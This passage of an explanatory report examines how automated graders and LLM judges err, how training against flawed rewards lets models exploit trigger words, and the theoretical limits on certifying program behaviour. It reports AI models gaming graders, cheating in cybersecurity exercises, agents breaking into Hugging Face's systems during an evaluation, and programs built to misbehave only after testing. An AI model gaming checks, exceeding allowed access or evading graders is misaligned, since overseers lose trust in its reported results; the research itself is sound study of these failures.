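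The researchers then combined the two methods by having a rule grade every answer and a language model review only the rejections. The share of right answers accepted rose by about three percentage points, and precision stayed above 98%. The combination works because the rule's passes are already reliable and the language model can introduce errors only among the answers the rule rejected.

### Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch

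A grader validated on one model's answers may miss most of the errors in a better model's answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models as both solvers and graders, without showing the graders any reference answers. On mathematics problems, the grader Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The researchers compared solvers on the same problems, so differences in question difficulty do not explain the gap.

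Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious slips, which a grader can notice without solving the problem. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake. Zhou and colleagues had a separate language model count surface-level errors, which became rarer as the solvers improved.

A grader's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, can rise even as the grader becomes nearly useless. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of the right answers from each of two models. Grading raises the share of right answers from 40% to 66% for the weaker model, but only from 80% to 82% for the stronger one. Precision is higher for the stronger model almost entirely because that model gets more answers right on its own.

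On hard problems, graders are more likely to make the opposite error and reject right answers. Gupta and Joshi note that graders in the same study rejected 49.0% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Graders often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject a right answer when their own is wrong. Zhou and colleagues found this mistake in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems.

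Models that were better at solving problems were generally better graders, so developers can reduce grading errors somewhat by using a stronger grader. But on hard mathematics problems, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected levelled off at around 65%, or a J of about 0.3. Current graders are much stronger than the ones in this study, but the models they grade are stronger too, so the problem probably remains when a developer has no better model to grade its best one.

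### Judges often make the same mistakes

Adding more judges would solve much of the problem if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether they are, using nine language models from seven companies. For 1,000 pairs of sentences, each judge decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

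The average correlation φ between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of independent votes from k judges as k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), which is about 2.2 for nine judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The nine judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and a predicted 94% for independent judges with the same individual error rates. Even unanimity was weak evidence that an answer was correct. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%), compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

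Choosing judges from different companies did not help much. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some "errors" were only disagreements with the most popular human answer. But the judges still had just 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. They also had about two effective votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. People share errors too, though less than the judges do. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset.

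Newer judges may err more independently of one another on open-ended work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. On average, the sets of errors overlapped by 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Some overlap happens by chance. If two independent judges each err on 20% of items, both err on 4% and at least one errs on 36%, so they share 11% of their combined errors. The measured overlap suggests that a second judge would catch many of the first one's mistakes, but it doesn't show that their errors are independent.

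### Fluent reasoning can hide bad logic

Process reward models grade each step of a solution instead of only the final answer, so in principle they should catch right answers with flawed reasoning. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two of these models by making different kinds of edits to solutions, some that should change the score and some that should not.

The Skywork and Qwen graders both did well when only the style changed. Rephrasing a solution or making it wordier nearly always moved its score by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they were inconsistent when the logic changed. When the researchers paired a solution with an unrelated question, Skywork typically lowered the score by about 0.8, while Qwen barely changed it. When they inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, Qwen gave some solutions the lowest possible score and left many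 others almost untouched.

Each grader in these tests caught some kinds of bad logic, so Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that such graders detect fluency rather than valid reasoning seems somewhat too strong. But a solution that answers a different question can still get a high score if it reads well, so the score does not certify that the reasoning is valid. The problem is worse when developers train a model against such a grader, as the next section explains.

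### Wrong verdicts and wrong rubrics

Developers often make quality easier to grade by breaking it into a rubric of weighted criteria. A judge decides whether the output meets each one, and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the weight of all the criteria. A score can be wrong because the judge misjudged a criterion or because the rubric leaves out something important.

Suppose a patient asks about taking paracetamol, and one criterion is "states the maximum daily dose and warns about liver damage". If an answer gives the dose without the warning and the judge marks the criterion as met, the verdict is wrong. Another answer might meet every criterion but add that alcohol protects the liver. If no criterion penalises false claims, even a perfect judge will give this dangerous answer full marks.

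Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured both problems. For wrong verdicts, they compared individual judges with the majority vote of three frontier models. On medical questions, they found:

| Judge | Agreed with the majority | Wrongly marked met | Wrongly marked unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
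| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

Each row adds up to 100%, so the errors are shares of all criteria. The false-positive rates, which count only unmet criteria, must be higher than these shares. The three frontier models could also share mistakes, although each agreed with human experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another.

When judges wrongly marked a criterion as met, they made one of three mistakes, each about equally often: they accepted an answer that met only part of the criterion, assumed something the answer didn't state, or accepted a related but different claim. Weak judges made far more of these mistakes than strong judges, but in nearly the same proportions.

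Judges can also be too strict. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* found that judges sometimes invent requirements, such as particular wording, and that GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as required in coding tasks. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) recommends reporting wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, because judges with similar overall scores can differ in which error they make more often.

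The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied also put 90.2% of their weight on criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% on criteria that checked whether claims were true or penalised unwanted content. This imbalance is understandable, because it is easier to list what a good answer should include than to list every way it could go wrong.

The researchers then had the same three frontier models compare a model's answers from before and after training on such a rubric. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. Without the rubric, they rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. The same judges made both comparisons, so most of the reversal must come from the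 rubric's criteria.

Rubric design can matter as much as the choice of judge. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) attributes roughly half of its grader's improvement in agreement with people to better rubrics, though it describes this evidence as anecdotal. Its rubrics avoid criteria that depend on one another, because an agent would then lose points several times for a single mistake. The rubric is also written before the judge sees the agent's work, since a model that writes and applies a rubric in one step tends to tailor the criteria to what the agent did.

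### What a score supports

The RAND study measured how close a simple judge can come to experts on open-ended work. It had GPT-4.1 grade each output in one step with a single rubric, then compared those scores with the experts' scores.

| Task | GPT-4.1's average error | Non-experts' average error |
|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4% of the scale | 15.9% |
| Biology answers | 12.0% | 18.7% |
| An agent ordering DNA online | 3.8% | Not tested |

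Dev and colleagues recruited only three non-experts for each task. After they adjusted for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's advantage remained statistically significant for essays but not for biology. GPT-4.1 was also more than a thousand times cheaper. More elaborate grading methods usually did worse.

These results cover only essays by school pupils and biology answers by Mistral-7B, a small and fairly weak model. A stronger model's errors are much harder to catch, so GPT-4.1 might agree with experts less often on biology answers from a current model. The researchers advise developers to validate a grader against experts in the relevant field before using it.

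When people have validated a grader on similar outputs, its score supports a prediction with a known error rate. Suppose a grader passes a set of answers to patients' questions, and doctors review 500 of them at random and approve 90%. If the next answer that passes comes from the same model and the same mix of questions, and the grader and its rubric have not changed, it has roughly a 90% chance of being approved by the doctors. The sampling error is about three percentage points either way. This estimate does not cover mistakes that the doctors themselves would miss.

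If a learned grader has not been validated on the kind of output it is grading, its error rates there are unknown, so a pass does not justify any particular level of confidence. Results from other tasks are a poor substitute because they range from nearly random to excellent. The score may still help people decide which outputs to review first, since a grader only has to be somewhat better than chance to be useful for sorting.

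## What happens when outputs are selected or trained to pass?

A grader's measured error rates apply only to outputs like those it was tested on. If a developer keeps sampling until an output passes, or trains a model to produce outputs that pass, wrong outputs that the grader accepts can become much more common. The harm from training depends less on how often the grader errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger those errors.

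### Trying until something passes

Suppose a model cannot solve a task, and the grader accepts 2% of its wrong answers. If the model makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, and any answer that passes is wrong. The grader's error rate is the same on every attempt, but it has 100 chances to make a mistake, and the developer sees only the answer it accepted.

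When tasks vary in difficulty, allowing more attempts can add mostly wrong answers to those that pass. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 tasks on its first attempt and can never solve the other 20, and the grader accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. With one attempt per task, 80 right answers and an average of 0.4 wrong ones pass, so precision is above 99%. With up to 100 attempts per task, the same 80 right answers pass, along with about 17 wrong ones, and precision falls to 82%.

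In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) sampled at least 200 model-written programs for each HumanEval problem, kept those that passed the original tests, and ran them on an expanded set of tests. The programs kept from weaker models were wrong more often. For some models, a program that passed the original tests was less likely to be correct than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so those models could not match GPT-4o's accuracy however many attempts they were given.

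Stroebl and colleagues also worked out how many attempts a developer should allow, counting each correct program as a gain of 1 and each incorrect program that passed as a loss. With a loss of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even if attempts cost nothing. With a large enough loss, it was best not to try at all. When the loss was small, the best limit varied a lot between models, and they could not explain why.

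Repeated attempts are harmless if the grader is sound. A model can submit a million invalid proofs to a Lean kernel that works as designed, and none will pass.

Many graders return a score instead of a verdict, so a developer can respond to false passes by raising the pass mark. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses how much this helps on a single question. Let π be the chance that an attempt is right, T the share of right answers that reach the pass mark, and F the share of wrong answers that do. If the developer resamples until an answer passes, that answer is right with probability Tπ/(Tπ + F(1 − π)), which is the grader's precision, and the average number of attempts is 1/(Tπ + F(1 − π)).

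The table applies these formulas to two invented graders and a model that is right 30% of the time. The graders perform identically until the developer raises the pass mark.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final answers right | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either grader, low pass mark | 90% | 30% | 56% | 2.1 |
| Grader A, high pass mark | 30% | 1% | 93% | 10.3 |
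| Grader B, high pass mark | 30% | 10% | 56% | 6.3 |

Raising the pass mark helps with grader A because few wrong answers get very high scores. With grader B, it removes right and wrong answers in the same proportion, so the developer needs three times as many attempts and accuracy doesn't improve. Dorner and colleagues proved that results from a few attempts cannot, in general, predict results from many. In their experiments with Qwen and Llama models as graders, some graders improved accuracy equally at first but by different amounts later. Picking the highest-scoring of N answers eventually reaches the same accuracy, but usually takes more computation.

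Training a model to pass is closely related to resampling. Suppose a developer rewards a model for passing and penalises it for departing from its original behaviour. Dorner and colleagues showed that as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the best strategy approaches giving each answer as often as resampling the original model until it passes would. The trained model then gives on its first attempt the sort of answer that previously took many attempts to find, including wrong answers that pass.

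### How training on automatic rewards works

In a common form of this training, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the grader gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The training program calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then adjusts the model to make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

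For example, if two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25. Each passing answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing answer about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The adjustment applies to the whole answer, so it also reinforces wording that had nothing to do with why the answer passed.

Random grading errors weaken this signal. If the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right, a right answer earns an average reward of one minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong answer earns the false-positive rate. The difference between these averages is J, the discrimination index.

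Rad and colleagues concluded from this that a model should improve when J is positive, stay about the same when J is zero and get worse when J is negative. They checked the prediction by adding random errors to the test results used to train a small model on Python problems. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved after training |
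|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

In theory, training with any positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect grader, but more slowly. The experiment stopped after 1,410 training steps, so it could not confirm this. Developers often penalise a model for departing from its original behaviour. The same theory implies that, with this penalty, a lower J reduces the final accuracy as well as the speed of training.

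Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training can tolerate a lot of random error. They reversed every test result for randomly chosen groups of answers, which reverses the advantages in those groups. If this happens to 20% of groups, the average training signal keeps its direction and 60% of its strength. At error rates up to 20%, the trained model's average score was within one point of the score from error-free training, although the statistical uncertainty allows for a loss of about four points. Reversing results for individual answers or tests did more damage, lowering the best scores by three to five points at a 10% error rate, but the researchers ran these versions only once or twice.

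### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A model cannot learn to exploit a random error, because nothing in its answer makes the error more likely. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted predictable errors in an otherwise perfect grader and compared their effects with those of random ones. The task was to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. These are the results for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B:

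| Error planted in the grader | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right value | 69.2% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

The grader that accepted half of all wrong answers at random did little harm, but training with a grader that a single trigger word could fool destroyed the model's ability to do the task. This collapse can happen even if the false-positive rate starts very low, because the rate rises as the model learns to use the trigger. J doesn't predict the collapse either, because the graders with trigger words never rejected a right answer and so J never became negative. The rule for random errors fails here because it assumes that every wrong answer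 is equally likely to pass.

The two trigger words had different effects because the models wrote different things along with them. Models trained with "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly did the sum correctly. Once nearly every answer passed, the advantages shrank towards zero and the models stopped improving. Models trained with "python" began writing what looked like a program, followed by an invented result. Rewarding the word also rewarded this habit, and the models lost the ability to do the sums.

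Egashira and colleagues then tried 51 three-word phrases as triggers. The outcome depended mainly on how often the model already used the phrase and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. A flaw does no harm if the model never produces the phrase that triggers it. One model, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" and learned almost as well as with a perfect grader. The original models also stopped exploiting "python" when it worked only half the time.

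Predictable false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the grader rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums. The researchers introduced all of these errors themselves and used only one kind of task, but they saw the same pattern in a 32-billion-parameter model.

Graders that nobody has sabotaged can cause a collapse too. Gupta and Joshi report that when Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a judge that accepted empty openings, 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:". They also describe a study in which a small model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31% when researchers trained it with rewards from a process reward model, which grades the steps of a solution.

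Testing a grader on ordinary outputs can be misleading, as Tiwari and colleagues' work on process reward models shows. Rephrasing an ordinary solution hardly changed its score. But after the researchers trained a model against one of these graders, rephrasing the model's solutions removed 43% of the reward it had gained, according to Gupta and Joshi. Much of the apparent improvement was therefore in style.

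Not every real flaw in a grader is exploitable. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training on a set of programming tests that accepts some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that these false passes inflated the training reward but did not affect accuracy on new problems, and did not become more common over 800 training steps. Gaps in tests are often specific to one task, so a model may not find a general way to exploit them.

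### Why studies of imperfect rewards disagree

The title *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* seems to contradict the findings of Zhu and Kang (2026) in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained a mathematics model using wrong answer keys taken from the model's own mistakes. When every key was wrong, the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark was 9 points lower than after training with correct keys.

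The two results are compatible because they involve different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a question came up, so the errors partly cancelled out. A wrong key rewards the same wrong answer every time, and in Zhu and Kang's experiment the model already tended to give that answer. The results are also closer at low error rates. With 10% of keys wrong, the average loss across benchmarks was only 1.5 points.

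Wrong answer keys in real data can be much more common than 10%. Zhu and Kang found and corrected errors in 372 of 600 sampled tasks in which a model translates questions into database queries. Models trained on the original sample were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected one.

Plesner and colleagues say that their random errors do not represent a grader with persistent blind spots. They also tried a more realistic setup, in which language models replaced the tests and predicted whether each program would pass. The trained model's best score was 90.0 out of 100 with the real tests, 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the reward kept rising after the real score had begun to fall. They did only one training run with each judge, but the results suggest that an imperfect grader is good enough only if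 its errors are close to random or hard to exploit.

### Gains from rewards that carry no information

In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues reported large gains from training with random rewards, even though J is zero for a random grader and the model should learn nothing from it. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on problems from a 2025 competition.

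Researchers have proposed three explanations. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a limit on how far each training step can change the model. They argue that clipping favours what the model already does often, including reasoning in the style of computer code, which works well on these problems. Other researchers suspect memorisation. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a new benchmark that the models could not have memorised, only correct rewards produced stable gains. A third group argues that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains and that the model's strength matters more, since the group found gains in some models outside the Qwen family.

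Zhu and Kang challenged Shao and colleagues' claim that training on wrong answer keys works nearly as well as training on right ones. They found that at least 16% of the wrong keys were actually right. After they removed these, training on the remaining keys was no better than rewarding the model for putting any answer in a box. Some of the gain from bad rewards may therefore come from learning the expected format.

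They also found that training with answer keys made of random numbers pushed the model below its starting point. This does not refute the result for random rewards, because a grader with random keys rejects almost every right answer, while a coin-toss grader accepts half of them.

The studies used different prompts, settings and models, so the dispute remains open. For now, a higher score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that the grader used in training was any good.

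### How often models game graders

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a weakness in the grading instead of doing the intended task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models did this when an honest solution was available. The tasks included processing data and speeding up programs, and the models had no instructions about evaluation integrity.

The reward hacking rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its original training with R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. The two models differ mainly in their later training, which for R1-Zero consisted of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning probably contributed to the gap, but this comparison doesn't prove it because other parts of the later training also differed. In 72% of reward hacking cases, the model's written reasoning included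 an explicit justification for the shortcut, often that it was a legitimate way to solve the problem.

A model with a rate of 0% may still game graders sometimes. Each model attempted only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of linked tasks, too few to rule out a rate of a few per cent. Thaman also found that models with rates near zero on the standard tasks took more shortcuts on harder versions.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), an audit by the security company Dreadnode, found much higher rates. It tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises, in which an agent has to break into a practice system and find a hidden code. In the basic version of the test, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. The grader was right that the agents had submitted the correct codes,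 but the passes that involved cheating were no evidence of skill.

Some of the "cheating" behind the 37.1% figure broke no stated rule, because the agents had web search and the basic instructions did not forbid them to use it. When the instructions explicitly banned such methods and threatened automatic failure, the share of attempts that involved cheating, successful or not, fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under one of the stricter prompts than they had before.

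The consequences can reach beyond a benchmark. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

### Making graders harder to game

Some reward hacking is easy to prevent. Thaman made the test environments more secure, for example by restricting which files an agent could read. The rate of reward hacking fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed as many tasks as before. But the benchmark's designer knew which shortcuts to look for, and a developer with a new environment may not.

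Repairing a grader can also leave weaknesses that nobody has found yet. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that retrained a language-model judge on short responses it had wrongly accepted. The retraining prevented all eight training collapses that the original judge had caused, but a new search found other short responses that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

Occasionally using a better grader helps, if one exists. Egashira and colleagues alternated their flawed graders with a perfect one. Using the perfect grader in one of every ten training steps was enough to get most of the stalled models improving again. Preventing the collapse caused by "python" required the perfect grader in every second step. In most cases, the model kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work.

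Newer models also seem to game graders less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks. The newest Anthropic models tested were Claude Opus 4.5 in Thaman's study and Claude Opus 4.8 in Dreadnode's audit, so both studies probably overstate how often current models game graders.

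Even a low rate of reward hacking can account for many of the passes on hard tasks. Suppose an agent games the grader in 1% of its attempts and always passes when it does, while its honest attempts pass 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, 10 pass by gaming the grader and about 50 pass honestly, so roughly one pass in six comes from gaming. If a developer trains the next model on only the passing attempts, gaming will be about 17 times as common in the training data as it was in the original attempts.

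## Can a program decide in advance what another program will do?

Training can teach a model to exploit whatever a grader fails to check. A grader that could predict from a program's code everything it would do would leave nothing to exploit, but no grader can do this correctly for every program. This limit is a mathematical theorem, so faster computers and better models will not remove it. The limit is narrower than it sounds, and some arguments that it makes AI safety impossible to certify go further than the theorem supports.

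### The halting problem

Some programs stop and others run forever. A program that counts down from 10 to 0 stops, while one that counts up from 1 until it reaches a negative number never does.

Suppose a grader D could take any program and any input and always determine correctly whether the program would eventually stop on that input. We could then write a program G that takes the text of a program p and uses D to check whether p would stop if given its own text as input. G loops forever if D's answer is "stops", and stops at once if D's answer is "runs forever". When we run G on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of D's answer about it. D is wrong in both cases, so no such grader can exist.

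Alan Turing published the original version of this result in 1936. The proof makes no assumption about how D works, so D could be a neural network far more intelligent than any person. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that no physical machine is likely to escape the limit, because even a quantum computer can only compute what an ordinary computer could with enough time and memory.

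We can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but waiting can't show that a program will never stop. No other procedure can show this for every program that runs forever. If one could, we could decide whether any given program stops by running that procedure alongside it and waiting for one of the two to give us an answer. No method can decide this for every program.

A property is confirmable if some procedure eventually confirms it for every program that has it and never confirms it for a program that lacks it. The procedure may run forever on programs that lack the property. Stopping is confirmable, but running forever is not.

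### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that the same limit applies to almost every question about what programs compute. His proof concerns properties that depend only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for all programs, whether they have it.

For example, suppose a grader could decide whether any program doubles every number it receives. To find out whether a program p stops on an input x, we could write a new program that first runs p on x, ignores the result, and then doubles its own input. The new program doubles every number if p stops, and never answers if p runs forever. The grader could therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no such grader can exist. A similar construction works for every other property the theorem covers.

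Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether the program has fewer than 100 lines. The theorem also leaves three ways to certify a program's behaviour.

The first is to prove something about a particular program. Fox stresses that the theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but does not show that any particular program is beyond proof. For example, it is easy to prove that a program consisting of the instruction "return 2 × n" doubles its input.

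A grader can also be sound if it is allowed to abstain. The Linux operating system, for instance, lets users add small programs to its core only if a built-in grader can prove them safe. The grader rejects the rest, including some that are safe.

Finally, developers can restrict the language. If every loop must state in advance how many times it will repeat, every program stops. That settles the halting problem for this language, but it may not settle other questions. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example that would work even with such loops. For any program p, a developer can write a second program that takes a number n, runs p for n steps, and returns 1 if p has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. The second program always stops. But it returns 0 for every n only if p never stops, so no grader can decide in every case whether a program like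 this always returns 0.

### Which rules can evidence confirm?

Pérez-Acle imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a grader that decides from the code whether each one may run. The programs must follow three rules, and "opening the safe" stands for any forbidden action.

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
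| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a program opens the safe, anyone who runs it for long enough will see it do so. Confirming that a program never opens the safe is harder. Consider the program "run p, and if it stops, open the safe". It never opens the safe exactly when p runs forever, so a procedure that could recognize every program that never opens the safe could also be used to recognize every program that never stops.

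For the secrecy rule, even leaks can be impossible to confirm. Suppose a program publishes "0" at once if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it first runs a program p and publishes "0" only if p stops. If p stops, the output is the same for both secrets, but if p runs forever, the program publishes nothing when the secret is 1, which reveals the secret. An observer who has seen no output can't confirm this leak, because the output might still come later.

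Similarly, a program that is slow to answer a request looks the same as one that will never answer it. Compliance with the third rule is no easier to confirm, because any finite record covers only finitely many requests.

Pérez-Acle proved a general result that explains the table. Evidence can confirm every case of compliance with a rule about visible behaviour only if, in each case, a finite record of what the program has done establishes compliance, whatever the program does later. He therefore advises people to require a visible action where they can, such as publishing a signed statement before acting. This makes the rule easier to certify, but it may not be the rule they wanted, since a program can publish a signed statement and then open the safe.

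He also shows how to construct a safe program that a given sound grader can't certify. The program, which is only slightly longer than the grader, searches for a certificate of its own safety that the grader would accept, and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound grader can't accept any such certificate, because the program would then find it and open the safe. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe but uncertified. A stronger grader could certify this program, but the same construction would produce another safe program that the stronger grader can't certify.

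### A short program that nobody can certify

In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens a safe if it finds a number that is not the sum of two primes. The program is only a few lines long and easy to understand, but it is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

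People have checked Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10^18 without finding an exception. Pérez-Acle ran the Goldbach program for up to a million steps, and the safe stayed closed. The same test caught a program that opens the safe when it finds a square of at least one million, which happened at step 1,001. But no such test can show that the Goldbach program is safe, because an exception could always lie beyond the last number checked. Certifying that the program is safe would amount to proving the conjecture, which was still open when *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) discussed it in December 2026.

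A proof may still be found, as one was for a very similar program. Suppose the program looks for two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, instead of two primes. Primes qualify, and so does 8, which is 2 × 2 × 2. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved that every even number above 2 is a sum of two such numbers, and that Lean verified the proof. The modified program will therefore never open the safe.

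AI is making proofs like this more common, so it should steadily increase the number of programs people can certify. Rice's theorem rules out only a single method that works for every program.

### What a time limit changes

Most systems stop a program that runs for too long. If the limit is T steps, a grader can find out whether the program opens the safe within the limit by running it for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions have no outside effect. The limit makes the question decidable, but Pérez-Acle proved that a grader that is always right must take about T steps on some programs.

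The proof resembles the one for the halting problem. For any grader, one can write a program that runs the grader on the program's own code. The program opens the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if it is "forbidden", so any verdict that leaves the program enough time to act is wrong. A grader that is always right must therefore take so long that the program reaches its limit first. Reading code can often be much faster than running it, but a grader that is always faster must sometimes be wrong or abstain.

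Pérez-Acle built such programs to defeat eight different graders, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The grader that ran the program for the whole limit was always right. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran the program for half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction.

Limited memory has a similar effect. A computer with m bits of memory can be in at most 2^m different states. If a program with no outside input runs for more steps than that, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. Whether it will open the safe is therefore decidable. But 300 bits, too few to store this sentence, allow about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For some programs of this size, a grader that is always right would need a comparable number of steps.

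### What a grader can still guarantee

A grader must accept the programs its users require and refuse the forbidden ones, which rarely requires recognising every safe program. Pérez-Acle showed that a grader can accept and refuse programs in this way, and always reach a verdict, exactly when some decidable set contains all of the required programs and none of the forbidden ones. If the grader is allowed never to reach a verdict on some programs, a confirmable set is enough.

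One such set contains every program without an instruction that opens the safe. Membership is easy to check, but the set excludes programs that contain the instruction but never reach it. Pérez-Acle measured how often this happens on tiny model machines that he could classify exactly. The set included 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

Other systems don't need to predict what a program will do. Ethereum, a network that runs programs submitted by strangers, charges for each step of computation, so no transaction can run forever. A monitor can block a forbidden operation when a program attempts it. A grader can also require a proof of safety with each program, which leaves the hard work of proving it safe to the program's author.

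Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs with 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and most of those opened the safe almost immediately. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones and a 16-step test missed 2.9%. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed only two programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. He left out programs whose behaviour he could not establish, which may include some of the hardest cases.

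However long the tests ran, they wrongly refused up to 0.37% of the programs that complied with the secrecy rule, depending on program length. The wrongly refused programs published the same endless report for both secrets but at different speeds, so one report was always longer when the test ended. Comparing the reports only up to the length of the shorter one would avoid this error, but it would miss programs that reveal the secret by stopping their report.

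The results suggest that programs that defeat a grader are rare unless someone searches for them. Random programs are a poor guide to what an AI model writes, though, especially if its training rewarded it for passing the same grader. Such a model could learn to write programs that misbehave only after the test is over.

### Does the theorem apply to AI models?

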